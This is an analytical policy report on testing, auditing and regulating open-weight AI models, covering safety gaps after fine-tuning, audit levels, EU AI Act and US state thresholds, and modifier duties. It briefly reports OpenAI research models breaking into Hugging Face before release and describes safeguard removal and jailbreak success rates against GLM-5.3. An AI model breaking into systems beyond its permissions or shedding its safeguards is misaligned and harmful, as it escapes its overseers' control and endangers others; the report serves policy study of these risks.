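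Test results for one form of attack don't carry over to others. Testers have concentrated on fine-tuning, but people also merge models, compress them and edit their weights directly. Casper and colleagues cite safeguards that withstand some of these changes and fail against others. Tse and colleagues report that some leading methods for removing knowledge from a model failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests the knowledge was still there. More robust defences often make the model less fluent or knowledgeable.

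Researchers use "safety gap" to mean the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. In gpt-oss, the gap was large on long-form biology questions, where the score rose from zero to above the expert level, although part of that increase came from extra training. The gap was small on cybersecurity tests because the released model never refused them. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger. If so, tests of the released file become more misleading as models become larger and more worrying.

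Tse and colleagues want risk estimates for open-weight models to show wider uncertainty than those for models available only through a company's interface. One way to do this would be to publish a score for the released model, another with refusals removed, and a third after the strongest fine-tuning the testers could manage. Even the highest score might be too low, since new prompting or training methods can draw out abilities that the model's developer never measured.

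### How few developers run these tests

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published in May by the research organisation RAND, argues that current evaluation practice, developed largely for closed models, overlooks risks specific to open ones. It proposes "proportional evaluation" approaches for open-weight models and compares them with what developers did for 37 model families released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Developers fulfilled the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4 for only one family, and for most families they fulfilled none.

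Some developers may have run tests that they didn't publish, but nobody else can rely on a test they can't confirm took place. The review suggests that most open-weight models currently have very little worst-case evidence for an auditor to check.

Full worst-case testing of every model would be wasteful. Most of the 2.5 million records on Hugging Face are for models that could not cause anything close to catastrophic harm, and Casper and colleagues note how much computing it would take to run tampering tests across thousands of models. Tse and colleagues propose scaling the effort to each model's ability. A release that exceeds the best closed models would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches them would follow standard test procedures, and one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation.

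On a scale of this kind, a new open-weight model as capable as an earlier one would fall into a lighter category if closed models had improved in the meantime, although it could do just as much harm. Wallace and colleagues recognise a similar problem, and advise developers to consider absolute danger as well as the danger a release adds. Tse and colleagues partly address the problem by setting fixed "red lines" at which release stops, and by asking developers to review periodically whether many small increases have added up.

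They also recommend new tests whenever a developer materially changes the training data, later training, architecture, the tools a model can use or the way it is released. Their example of good practice is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Security partners examined it in controlled settings, then more people got access through an online service, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is a company's favourable account of its own release, but the order of events gave outsiders a chance to find problems while Z.AI could still act on them. The later Firefox result shows that completing the evaluations does not make the published model harmless.

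### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois will require an annual safety audit from 2028 for developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or Senate Bill 315, covers open weights because it defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. These details come from the engrossed bill, the version that one chamber sent to the other.

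The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the section of the Act on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a document describing its approach to ten matters. These include how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors and decides whether to deploy a model. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside assessors.

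In the audit report, the auditor must describe any material departure from these requirements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce them. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it may restrict copying or require the auditor to read them on site. It then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

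None of this obliges the auditor to decide whether the released weights are safe. The Act lets the company define its own thresholds and doesn't specifically require a worst-case evaluation. A developer could promise in its framework to test only the weights it plans to release, keep that promise, and receive a clean audit. The audit would be correct about compliance, but a customer couldn't rely on it as evidence about modified versions of the weights.

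The gap might narrow, because the framework must also describe how the company incorporates national standards and industry best practice. If tampering tests became standard, a developer that omitted them would have to explain its approach. But the bill requires a company to describe and follow an approach, and that approach could be weak.

Still, an auditor with a right to all necessary materials could presumably have read a company's internal thresholds, checked when the company wrote them and compared them with the test results, which METR could not do. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor might have caught a developer that had exaggerated the strength of its tests.

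The bill calls for an annual audit but doesn't require developers to finish one before each release, which is a problem for open weights. If an auditor discovers months later that an open-weight developer skipped its own release procedure, the developer can only do better with its next model. The company must also retain the full audit report for as long as it deploys a model plus five years, but the bill doesn't explain when deployment ends for a model that others continue to copy.

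### Which assurance levels survive release

Brundage and colleagues describe a more demanding kind of audit, with four levels. A level 1 audit typically takes a few weeks to a few months, works mainly through the company's online interface and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. In a level 2 audit, which takes months and might cost $1 million or more, auditors read internal safety documents, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests. At level 3, auditors stay for years, with full access to every model and to relevant decisions as the company makes them. Level 4 adds hardware checks and unannounced inspections to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that level 3 and level 4 audits could each cost several million dollars a year.

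Once a model's weights are public, an auditor no longer has to negotiate some kinds of access, such as permission to fine-tune the model. But the download doesn't include earlier versions of the model, test logs or records of who approved the release. The table applies the four levels to a model whose weights are already public.

| Level | What the auditor can still establish | What the auditor can no longer establish |
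|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | How the released file behaves in a few weeks of testing | That filters around the model will block harmful requests, since users can remove them |
| 2, moderate | Whether the company ran the tests it described and followed its release procedure | That the version people use is the one the auditor examined |
| 3, high | What the company is training now and how it decides on its next release | That monitoring will detect a dangerous change in how people use the published model |
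| 4, very high | Whether the company concealed a training run or a dangerous test result | That nobody is running a dangerous version on other hardware |

An audit finding about what a developer did before release stays true whatever others later do with the weights. For example, an auditor might confirm that the developer fine-tuned its model with a certain budget and obtained certain scores. But findings about current use hold only for the services the developer runs itself. Level 2 work before release would therefore produce much of the evidence that a buyer of an open-weight model could use, while years of level 3 monitoring would mostly yield information about the developer's future models.

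A high assurance level also reflects confidence in an audit's finding, even when the finding is bad. Brundage and colleagues allow that an audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. For open weights, an auditor might conclude with equal confidence that the company did everything it promised and that a skilled person can remove the model's safeguards in an afternoon.

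### A certificate for one file

An assessor could avoid some confusion by tying each finding to the exact file tested with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and with a modern method it is practically impossible to construct another file with the same hash. A signed statement, or attestation, could list the tests, the assumed attacker, the date and the hash of the weights. A hospital that downloaded the model could then recalculate the hash and know within minutes whether it had the file the assessor examined.

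The worst-case evaluation of gpt-oss would not have qualified, because OpenAI tested a near-final version. The difference probably didn't matter, but the assessor would have to explain why or repeat the tests on the final file.

The hash identifies the file but does not show that it is safe. It also cannot distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones, because compressing a model changes the hash just as training it to help with fraud does. Many users run compressed copies, so an attestation limited to the original file's behaviour would often cover a version they don't use.

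An attestation about the worst case can cover modified versions as well as the released file. Suppose an assessor finds that nobody with $1 million and a specified kind of expertise could make a particular file useful for building a biological weapon. If the finding is correct, it covers every derivative such a person could make from the file, including ones that don't exist yet. It stops applying when someone spends more than $1 million or merges the file with a model that has the missing knowledge. It may also fail when several modifiers build on each other's work, as in METR's example of the start-up.

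A user would also need to know that a derivative came from the attested file. Casper and colleagues describe statistical methods that can reconstruct family relationships between models from their weights, and others that test whether two models were trained independently. Developers can also embed identifying marks in the weights, but making these both robust and hard to notice is difficult. Marks that depend on how a program generates text are less useful because a user can switch programs.

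Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification list the conditions it depends on, so that its findings lapse when those conditions change. For a closed service, the relevant change is often a new version of the model or its filters. A published file stays the same, but researchers find better ways to remove safeguards, computing gets cheaper, and new software lets the model search the web or work longer on a task. Any of these changes could make a two-year-old attestation false without altering the file's hash.

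An attestation for open weights should therefore have a fixed expiry date and lapse early if someone demonstrates a substantially better attack. The assessor would have to define "substantially" in advance. Brundage and colleagues admit that, even for closed models, there is no agreement yet on how large a change in capability should trigger a new certification.

For open weights, a lapsed certificate is useful only to people still deciding whether to offer or install the model, such as a host or a hospital. The people most likely to misuse a model will not care whether its certificate has expired.

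### What outsiders can check for themselves

Outsiders can rerun a test on a published model without trusting the original testers about which version they used. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, lists fixed versions, reproducible attack methods and community review among the possible advantages of evaluating open weights. A company that offers a closed model may update it between two experiments, so researchers who get different results can't always tell whether the first team made a mistake or the model changed.

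Access to the weights also allows kinds of research that an online interface does not. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* identifies eight broad uses of AI models in published research. Five were possible only with the weights, and two others, fine-tuning and the study of a model's internal workings, mostly required them. An assessor also needs both of these for a worst-case evaluation. If OpenAI had been wrong about gpt-oss, an outside laboratory with enough money could have shown it by experiment, but nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for o3 without the company's help.

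*EvalSafetyGap* warns, however, against treating access as evidence of good behaviour, and recommends that evaluators report a model's openness separately from how well it resists attack. Even when anyone can inspect a model, it's possible that nobody competent has. Researchers tend to study famous models, while a little-known derivative may have thousands of users and no independent tests. Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to identify models that break the platforms' rules.

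Most outside scrutiny also begins only after release. Staged access can let some of it start earlier, as it did for Kimi K3, but the developer still has to act on what the testers find.

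## Duties on the original developer

If outsiders can usually examine a model only once its weights are public, someone else has to check it before then, and the obvious candidate is the company that trained it. Supporters of this view argue that the original developer must show that the model is acceptably safe before publishing it, because publication is the last moment when one party controls the model, the developer knows the model better than anyone else, and the people who handle it later may be anonymous or unable to pay.

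### The last moment of central control

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026. By 6 September, the model's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. The count includes repeated and automated downloads, so the number of people who had the model was much lower. But Z.ai could not have recalled any of the copies if it had found a serious flaw in the second week.

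The claim about control is therefore correct, but the important decisions come earlier than it implies. Tse and colleagues point out that nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned, so a developer's most lasting choices come before training, when it selects the data. They want developers to estimate at that stage how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. A developer that waits until the model is finished to look for danger can still delay its release, limit access or retrain it, but each costs more than planning ahead would have.

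Control before release is useful only if test results can change the release decision. Moonshot had four days' public notice of a weakness in Kimi K3 and still published the model on schedule. Other government tests came too late to affect release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) completed its assessment on 8 July. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights came out. Both assessments could still help people decide whether to use the models.

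### How well developers know their models

Only the original developer has the training records, the earlier versions and the results of tests it chose not to publish, but it can still misjudge its own model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made all its improvements in later training. *GLM-5.3* reports that during this training "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

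*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, so an independent replication would be useful. Anyone with enough hardware can attempt one, because the weights are public.

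The developer's knowledge of the model is a good reason to require it to run tests and hand over its records, but a weaker reason to let it judge the results, particularly when it has spent a lot of money on the model and announced a release date.

### Later parties who can't be found or can't pay

Some modifiers are known only by a username, but others are large companies with addresses and assets, such as Microsoft, a bank that connects a model to its payment system, or the company behind Cursor. If one of these companies causes harm, there is no need to hold the original developer responsible merely because someone else in the chain might have been anonymous.

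If a stranger strips a model's safeguards and uses it for fraud, the stranger may have no money, leaving the original developer as the only party worth suing. That bears on who should compensate the victim, but it does not show that the developer was careless. The developer could, however, predict that some users would be impossible to hold to account, and this matters for testing before release. Tse and colleagues observe that publishing the weights exposes a model to every kind of user at once, from novices to well-funded groups, with no way to admit some and exclude others. A developer that knows this should not test its model as if every user were bound by a contract.

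### Unforeseeable uses, cost and foreign developers

A worst-case evaluation directly tests whether a person with a stated budget could make the model help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Critics object that no developer can foresee what others will do with its weights. Tse and colleagues describe how people may adapt the same model for healthcare, finance or a private project, under different laws and with different supervision. But a developer doesn't have to predict every use to run this evaluation.

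The argument for requiring developers to test models before release is convincing for a few dangerous abilities, but less so for harms that come from ordinary ones, as in the alleged military use of Llama. Such a duty therefore covers only some of the harm people cause with open weights.

Cost is a serious problem for universities and small companies. Even the least demanding audit that Brundage and colleagues describe might cost $300,000 or more. Most proposals therefore exempt less capable models, and Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier. This works if the exemption depends on what the model can do. An exemption based on the developer's size would also cover a small company that had made a dangerous model, perhaps by further training someone else's weights. Public institutes could do more of the testing for such companies.

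A national law may also miss the developers that matter most, since many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese. If the United States burdened only its own developers, users might switch to foreign models that nobody had tested. However, the EU AI Act does apply to foreign developers that place a model on the EU market. Governments can also test a foreign model without its developer's help if the developer offers it as an online service before releasing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI did this with K3, although they had no power to delay the release.

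### Anthropic's call for mandatory testing

Another objection is that pre-release duties would favour companies that keep their weights private. In July 2026, Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was responding to reports that US officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies had signed a letter supporting open weights, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

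Amodei denied this and argued that a ban would not work, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He proposed testing models before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment is whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so it would need the Chinese government's agreement. He thought China might agree because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

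Anthropic has a clear commercial interest in this. It sells access to closed models, and customers can instead run open-weight models for little more than the cost of computing. A test that accounts for later modification would also be harder for open models to pass. In his statement, Amodei also asks for tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's outputs. Both measures would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

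None of this makes the proposal wrong. If publishing a model's weights gives attackers more help than selling supervised access does, a fair test should show the difference. But the number of open models that failed would depend on the details, and Amodei does not define "sufficiently capable" or say who would run the tests or what would happen after a bad result. Companies that sell closed models should not set those terms alone. The rules would also have to cover testing inside such companies, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while one of them was still unreleased.

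Amodei disagrees with the open letter about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that capable models could help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while a defence would take years. In cybersecurity the evidence is more mixed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's claim that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high. Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions, but testing can settle only part of them, because it can measure whether a model writes a working attack but not how quickly hospitals and small companies will install the fix.

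Anthropic and the company AE Studio developed a possible technical solution called modular training. A developer concentrates selected abilities in separate parts of the model and leaves those parts out of the published file. If this worked on large models, a company could publish a useful model and keep the dangerous part private. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated it only at small scale.

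### What open-source release changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act exempts some open-weight developers from duties that closed-model companies have. The European Commission explains the exemption in its guidance on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough guide, these include models that generate language, images or video and took more than 10^23 operations to train. The table shows the main duties.

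| Duty on the original developer | Closed model | Qualifying open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
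| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial tests, and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it freely, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. Llama is a doubtful candidate because it bans military use, and GLM-5.3 is doubtful because its licence restricts large companies. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review before it can sell access to GLM-5.3.

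The Commission justifies the exemption by the transparency of open models and their value for research. This makes sense for documentation, because an engineer with the weights and architecture can work out much of what a manual would contain. But transparency doesn't reduce the danger from abilities such as helping someone attack a power grid, so the exemption ends when a model counts as a systemic-risk model, one whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

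The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute would suggest, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold.

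This notification matters especially for open weights because it can reach the regulator while the developer still has the only copy. The other duties may come later. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Act's treatment of unreleased models, argues that many of these duties apply only once a company places the model on the market, and that the Act's definition excludes models used for research before then. Offering the weights for download counts as placing the model on the market, so a company might not owe its safety assessment until the day it loses control of the copies.

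### Monitoring a model that others run

The developer of a model with systemic risk must track serious incidents, which is difficult when other people run the model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, offers a choice of methods. A developer can collect feedback from users, open a reporting channel, pay people who find flaws, or watch software repositories and public forums for signs of misuse. It can also analyse logs, but an open-weight developer can do that only for its own online service. To find incidents elsewhere, it can read police and media reports, research papers and incident databases.

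The code therefore does not require anything impossible, but these methods produce much weaker evidence than logs do. A company that monitors Hugging Face will notice a popular "uncensored" derivative but not a fraudster with a private copy. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse on a company's own service as an indirect sign of what people may be doing with downloaded copies. If Moonshot saw a new kind of hacking request from its paying customers, it could warn others to expect the same from people running K3 privately. This could help defenders, though Moonshot would still not know how common the private abuse was.

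Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that does not sign still has the same legal duties, but must explain to the European Commission why its own methods are adequate.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and have a model removed from the market (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

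The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. 虎嗅网 reported that the requests went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers, across several regions. The Commission has not published the full list, so it is unclear how many recipients are open-weight developers. The office may struggle to examine many answers closely because its evaluation unit has 36 staff, or roughly one for each recipient, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

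The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI can answer the question about monitoring from its own records. Z.ai could do the same for its online service, but for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3 it would have to rely on the code's indirect methods.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) calls recall the Act's strongest remedy. Recall suits a closed model, which its developer can switch off, but for an open-weight model the Commission could only order the developer to stop offering the file in the EU. An order to test further or postpone publication would be more useful, provided it came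 before release.

In late November, the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, and civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both companies keep the weights of their leading models private, so the best-known enforcement so far reveals little about how the Commission will treat an open-weight developer that breaks the rules.

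### California's vetoed SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have placed heavier duties on original developers than any state law does now. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely before training began. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling mass casualties or similarly grave harm.

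The shutdown duty alarmed supporters of open weights, because no developer can shut down copies on other people's machines. The legislature amended the bill so that the duty applied only to copies and derivatives the developer still controlled. A developer could then have published its weights and still complied, but the shutdown power would not have protected anyone from copies that others had downloaded.

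The bill also set a threshold for passing responsibility for a derivative to the person who modified it. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Otherwise, the result would have remained a derivative of the original. People can remove safeguards for a tiny fraction of $10 million, so almost every "uncensored" version would have remained the original developer's responsibility. That developer would have had to take reasonable care over the risk of derivatives before releasing the model, but would not have been liable for every crime committed with them.

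Making the original developer answer for modified versions of its model gave it a strong reason to run worst-case evaluations. But the developer could neither choose nor supervise the modifiers, so holding it responsible is hard to defend if it had tested carefully. The EU guidance makes the modifier responsible once it uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Most fine-tuning falls below that threshold.

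Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The state laws that followed dropped the shutdown duty and the ban on releases with unreasonable risk, but they kept the focus on size that he had criticised.

### The 10^26 and $500 million thresholds

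California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish basic information about each new model by the time they deploy it and report critical safety incidents. Developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois SB 315 use the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois also requires an annual audit of companies above both.

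SB 53 does not exempt open weights. Like the Illinois Act, it counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it. A company as large as Meta would owe the full set of duties if it published a model above the computing threshold. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that published such a model would owe only the lighter duties in California. If either company published a model below the threshold, these laws would not require an assessment of it, whatever it could do.

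A rule of thumb helps to show which models that leaves out. Training takes about six operations for each parameter in use and each token of training text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU threshold but well below the American one. DeepSeek's V3, also from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

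Newer models have used far more computation, and later training adds to the total. 虎嗅网 notes that California counts retraining as well as the original run. But efficient designs let a developer build a capable model under a fixed limit. GLM-5.3 became much better at hacking without a new base model, so the amount of computation can be a poor guide to a change in risk. The EU can deal with such cases by designating a model below its threshold.

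The revenue threshold protects small companies from compliance costs, but it also exempts some companies that could afford them. The state laws' thresholds are based on revenue, not on valuations such as Moonshot's. A company can therefore raise billions of dollars, publish a frontier model and have fewer obligations than an older company with a larger business and a weaker model. Even where the laws cover a Chinese company, a state attorney general may find it hard to collect a fine if the company has no American office or assets.

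The laws also deal mainly with disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Offenders adapt some image models to make abuse material, and the companies that developed those models would probably not have to assess that harm, even if they were above both thresholds.

### Lower thresholds for open release

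In the voluntary framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues base a developer's duties on risk instead of computation or revenue. They ask developers to consider how people will deploy the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. Publishing the weights increases the risk from the first three, because more people can use and change the model, and nobody supervises them all. Tse and colleagues conclude that a level of ability acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one.

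Suppose a model can find serious flaws in widely used software. A company that sells access can check its customers, block suspicious requests and close accounts, so it may be able to offer the model at an acceptable risk. If it published the weights, it could no longer rely on those measures, and the framework would require it to treat the ability as dangerous at a lower level of capability. Society's defences can raise that level. If software companies had already used similar models to repair most of the flaws, the same release would do less harm.

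The developer then places the model in one of three zones. A green-zone model can be released with open weights, provided the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously modified versions. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer might give access to vetted researchers, approve each person who downloads the model, or offer it only as an online service while it continues testing. A red-zone model has crossed a fixed limit, and the developer suspends its release. If the developer discovers the danger only after publishing the weights, the best option under the framework is a response by hosts, repositories and defenders.

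The yellow zone is the most useful part, because companies often discuss release as a choice between publishing the weights and keeping them secret. But the framework gives no numbers for how much lower the thresholds for open models should be. It recommends an overall judgement across the four considerations, so two companies could place the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the framework. An auditor could check that a company had followed the steps, but would struggle to show that it had chosen the wrong zone.

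The framework also leaves out the risk of losing control of a model, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that this risk is greater with open release than with closed release. That is debatable, since OpenAI could at least deactivate the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios reported that only selected security partners had access at first, and that Z.ai acknowledged it would lose control over how people used the model once the weights were public.

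Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quoted one view that the launch showed China's management of open-weight risks was becoming more sophisticated. They also reported that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training is part of the published weights.

A staged release can therefore make a model look safer than it will be once its weights are public. If the partners tested GLM-5.3 with all its protections in place, their results applied to the online service, not to the weights that Z.ai later published. They would have needed to test the weights without those protections, and preferably a version fine-tuned for attacks, to inform the final release decision.

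The two-week delay gave defenders some time, since partners could use the model to look for flaws before everyone else had it. But many organisations take much longer than two weeks to install repairs. Defenders also have less time in general than they used to. UK AISI measured a lag in cyber abilities of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and the leading open-weight models have since narrowed that lag to four to seven months.

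Tse and colleagues do not say which zone Z.ai assigned to GLM-5.3. If it was yellow, full publication needs an explanation. If it was green, Z.ai must have judged that even a maliciously modified version posed an acceptable risk, which is hard to reconcile with considering the model dangerous enough to delay. Z.ai could have made its decision easier to check by stating on 14 August which test results would stop it from publishing the weights.

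## Duties on those who modify the model

The main argument for giving modifiers their own duties is that they choose the changes and can test the results. Within nine days of GLM-5.3's release, people had published 40 modified versions, which Z.ai could not have tested before releasing the model.

Few people would want every modifier to take on all the duties of a company that trains a model from scratch, so the law needs a threshold beyond which the modifier becomes responsible for the changed model. A change that crosses this threshold is a substantial modification. Compressing the weights hardly creates a new model, but training a general model on a vast collection of virology papers perhaps does.

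### The European test of significant change

The EU AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", normally the organisation that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

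Because the one-third figure is only indicative, a small modification that made a model far more dangerous could in principle meet the general test. But the European Commission tells companies, in its answers to common questions, that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it defines by that figure. A modifier well below the threshold would therefore have good reason to think that the Commission will not treat it as a provider.

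The threshold applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the final guidelines with the consultation draft, explains that later training by the original developer never creates a new model. Z.ai therefore remains responsible for GLM-5.3, however much computation its later training took. An outside company that did the same training would stay below the threshold if it used less than a third of the computation used to train the base model.

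### The one-third rule in numbers

The approximation of six operations per parameter per token shows how high the threshold is. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. Suppose a hospital then fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of discharge letters:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) ≈ 4.2 × 10^18 operations

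The threshold is 500,000 times the computation the hospital used. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so the rule in effect compares amounts of training text. To become a provider, the hospital would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer used. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally. A fixed computation threshold, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, allows less additional training text for a large model than for a small one.

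Fine-tuning on the hospital's scale can still weaken safeguards. Hacker and Holweg warn in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, a marked and unexpected change in how a model behaves. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, describes institutions that used fairly small datasets to quickly change what an open-weight model could do. Deliberate attacks also take little compute. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens, which on the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, or roughly one 17,000th of the threshold.

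Computation measures how much training somebody has added, but not what the model learned from it. Training on ten million tokens of discharge letters takes as much computation as training on ten million tokens of instructions for writing malware. The measure also misses changes that involve little or no training, such as merging two models or editing weights directly.

The threshold is a poor way to decide who should run safety tests, but it makes sense for deciding who must write new documents. The Commission reasons that a modification large enough to meet the threshold will probably have used a lot of new data, so the original developer's training summary and copyright policy no longer cover everything in the model.

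Modifiers may not know how much computation the original developer used. If they cannot estimate it either, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold:

| Original model | Threshold when the training computation is unknown |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model without systemic risk | A third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations |
| Systemic-risk model | A third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations |

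For the 70-billion-parameter model, the substitute threshold is about one-sixtieth of the real one, and a modifier would reach it after training on about 80 billion tokens. A modifier who lacks the information to calculate the real threshold can therefore become a provider sooner than one who has it. Anyone can count the parameters in a published file, but the developer may not have disclosed the number of training tokens.

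### What a new provider owes

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added. The open-source exemption can reduce these duties further. If a company trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another 6 trillion tokens and published the result under a qualifying licence, it would need a copyright policy and a training summary for the new data, but no technical documentation or safety evaluation.

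If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Act presumes that the modified model is one too, and the modifier takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties. The Commission's reason is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk.

By this reasoning, the original developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications. That is often true of deliberate attacks, because the developer can simulate them in a worst-case evaluation. A merge with another company's model would be much harder to anticipate.

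The guidelines do not specify who is responsible for changes below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible for compliance unless the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name or trademark. Hacker and Holweg also think that branding can make a company a provider. They argue that a firm that called an adapted model "PromptCompany-GPT" would take on a provider's duties, but one that chose an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" would not.

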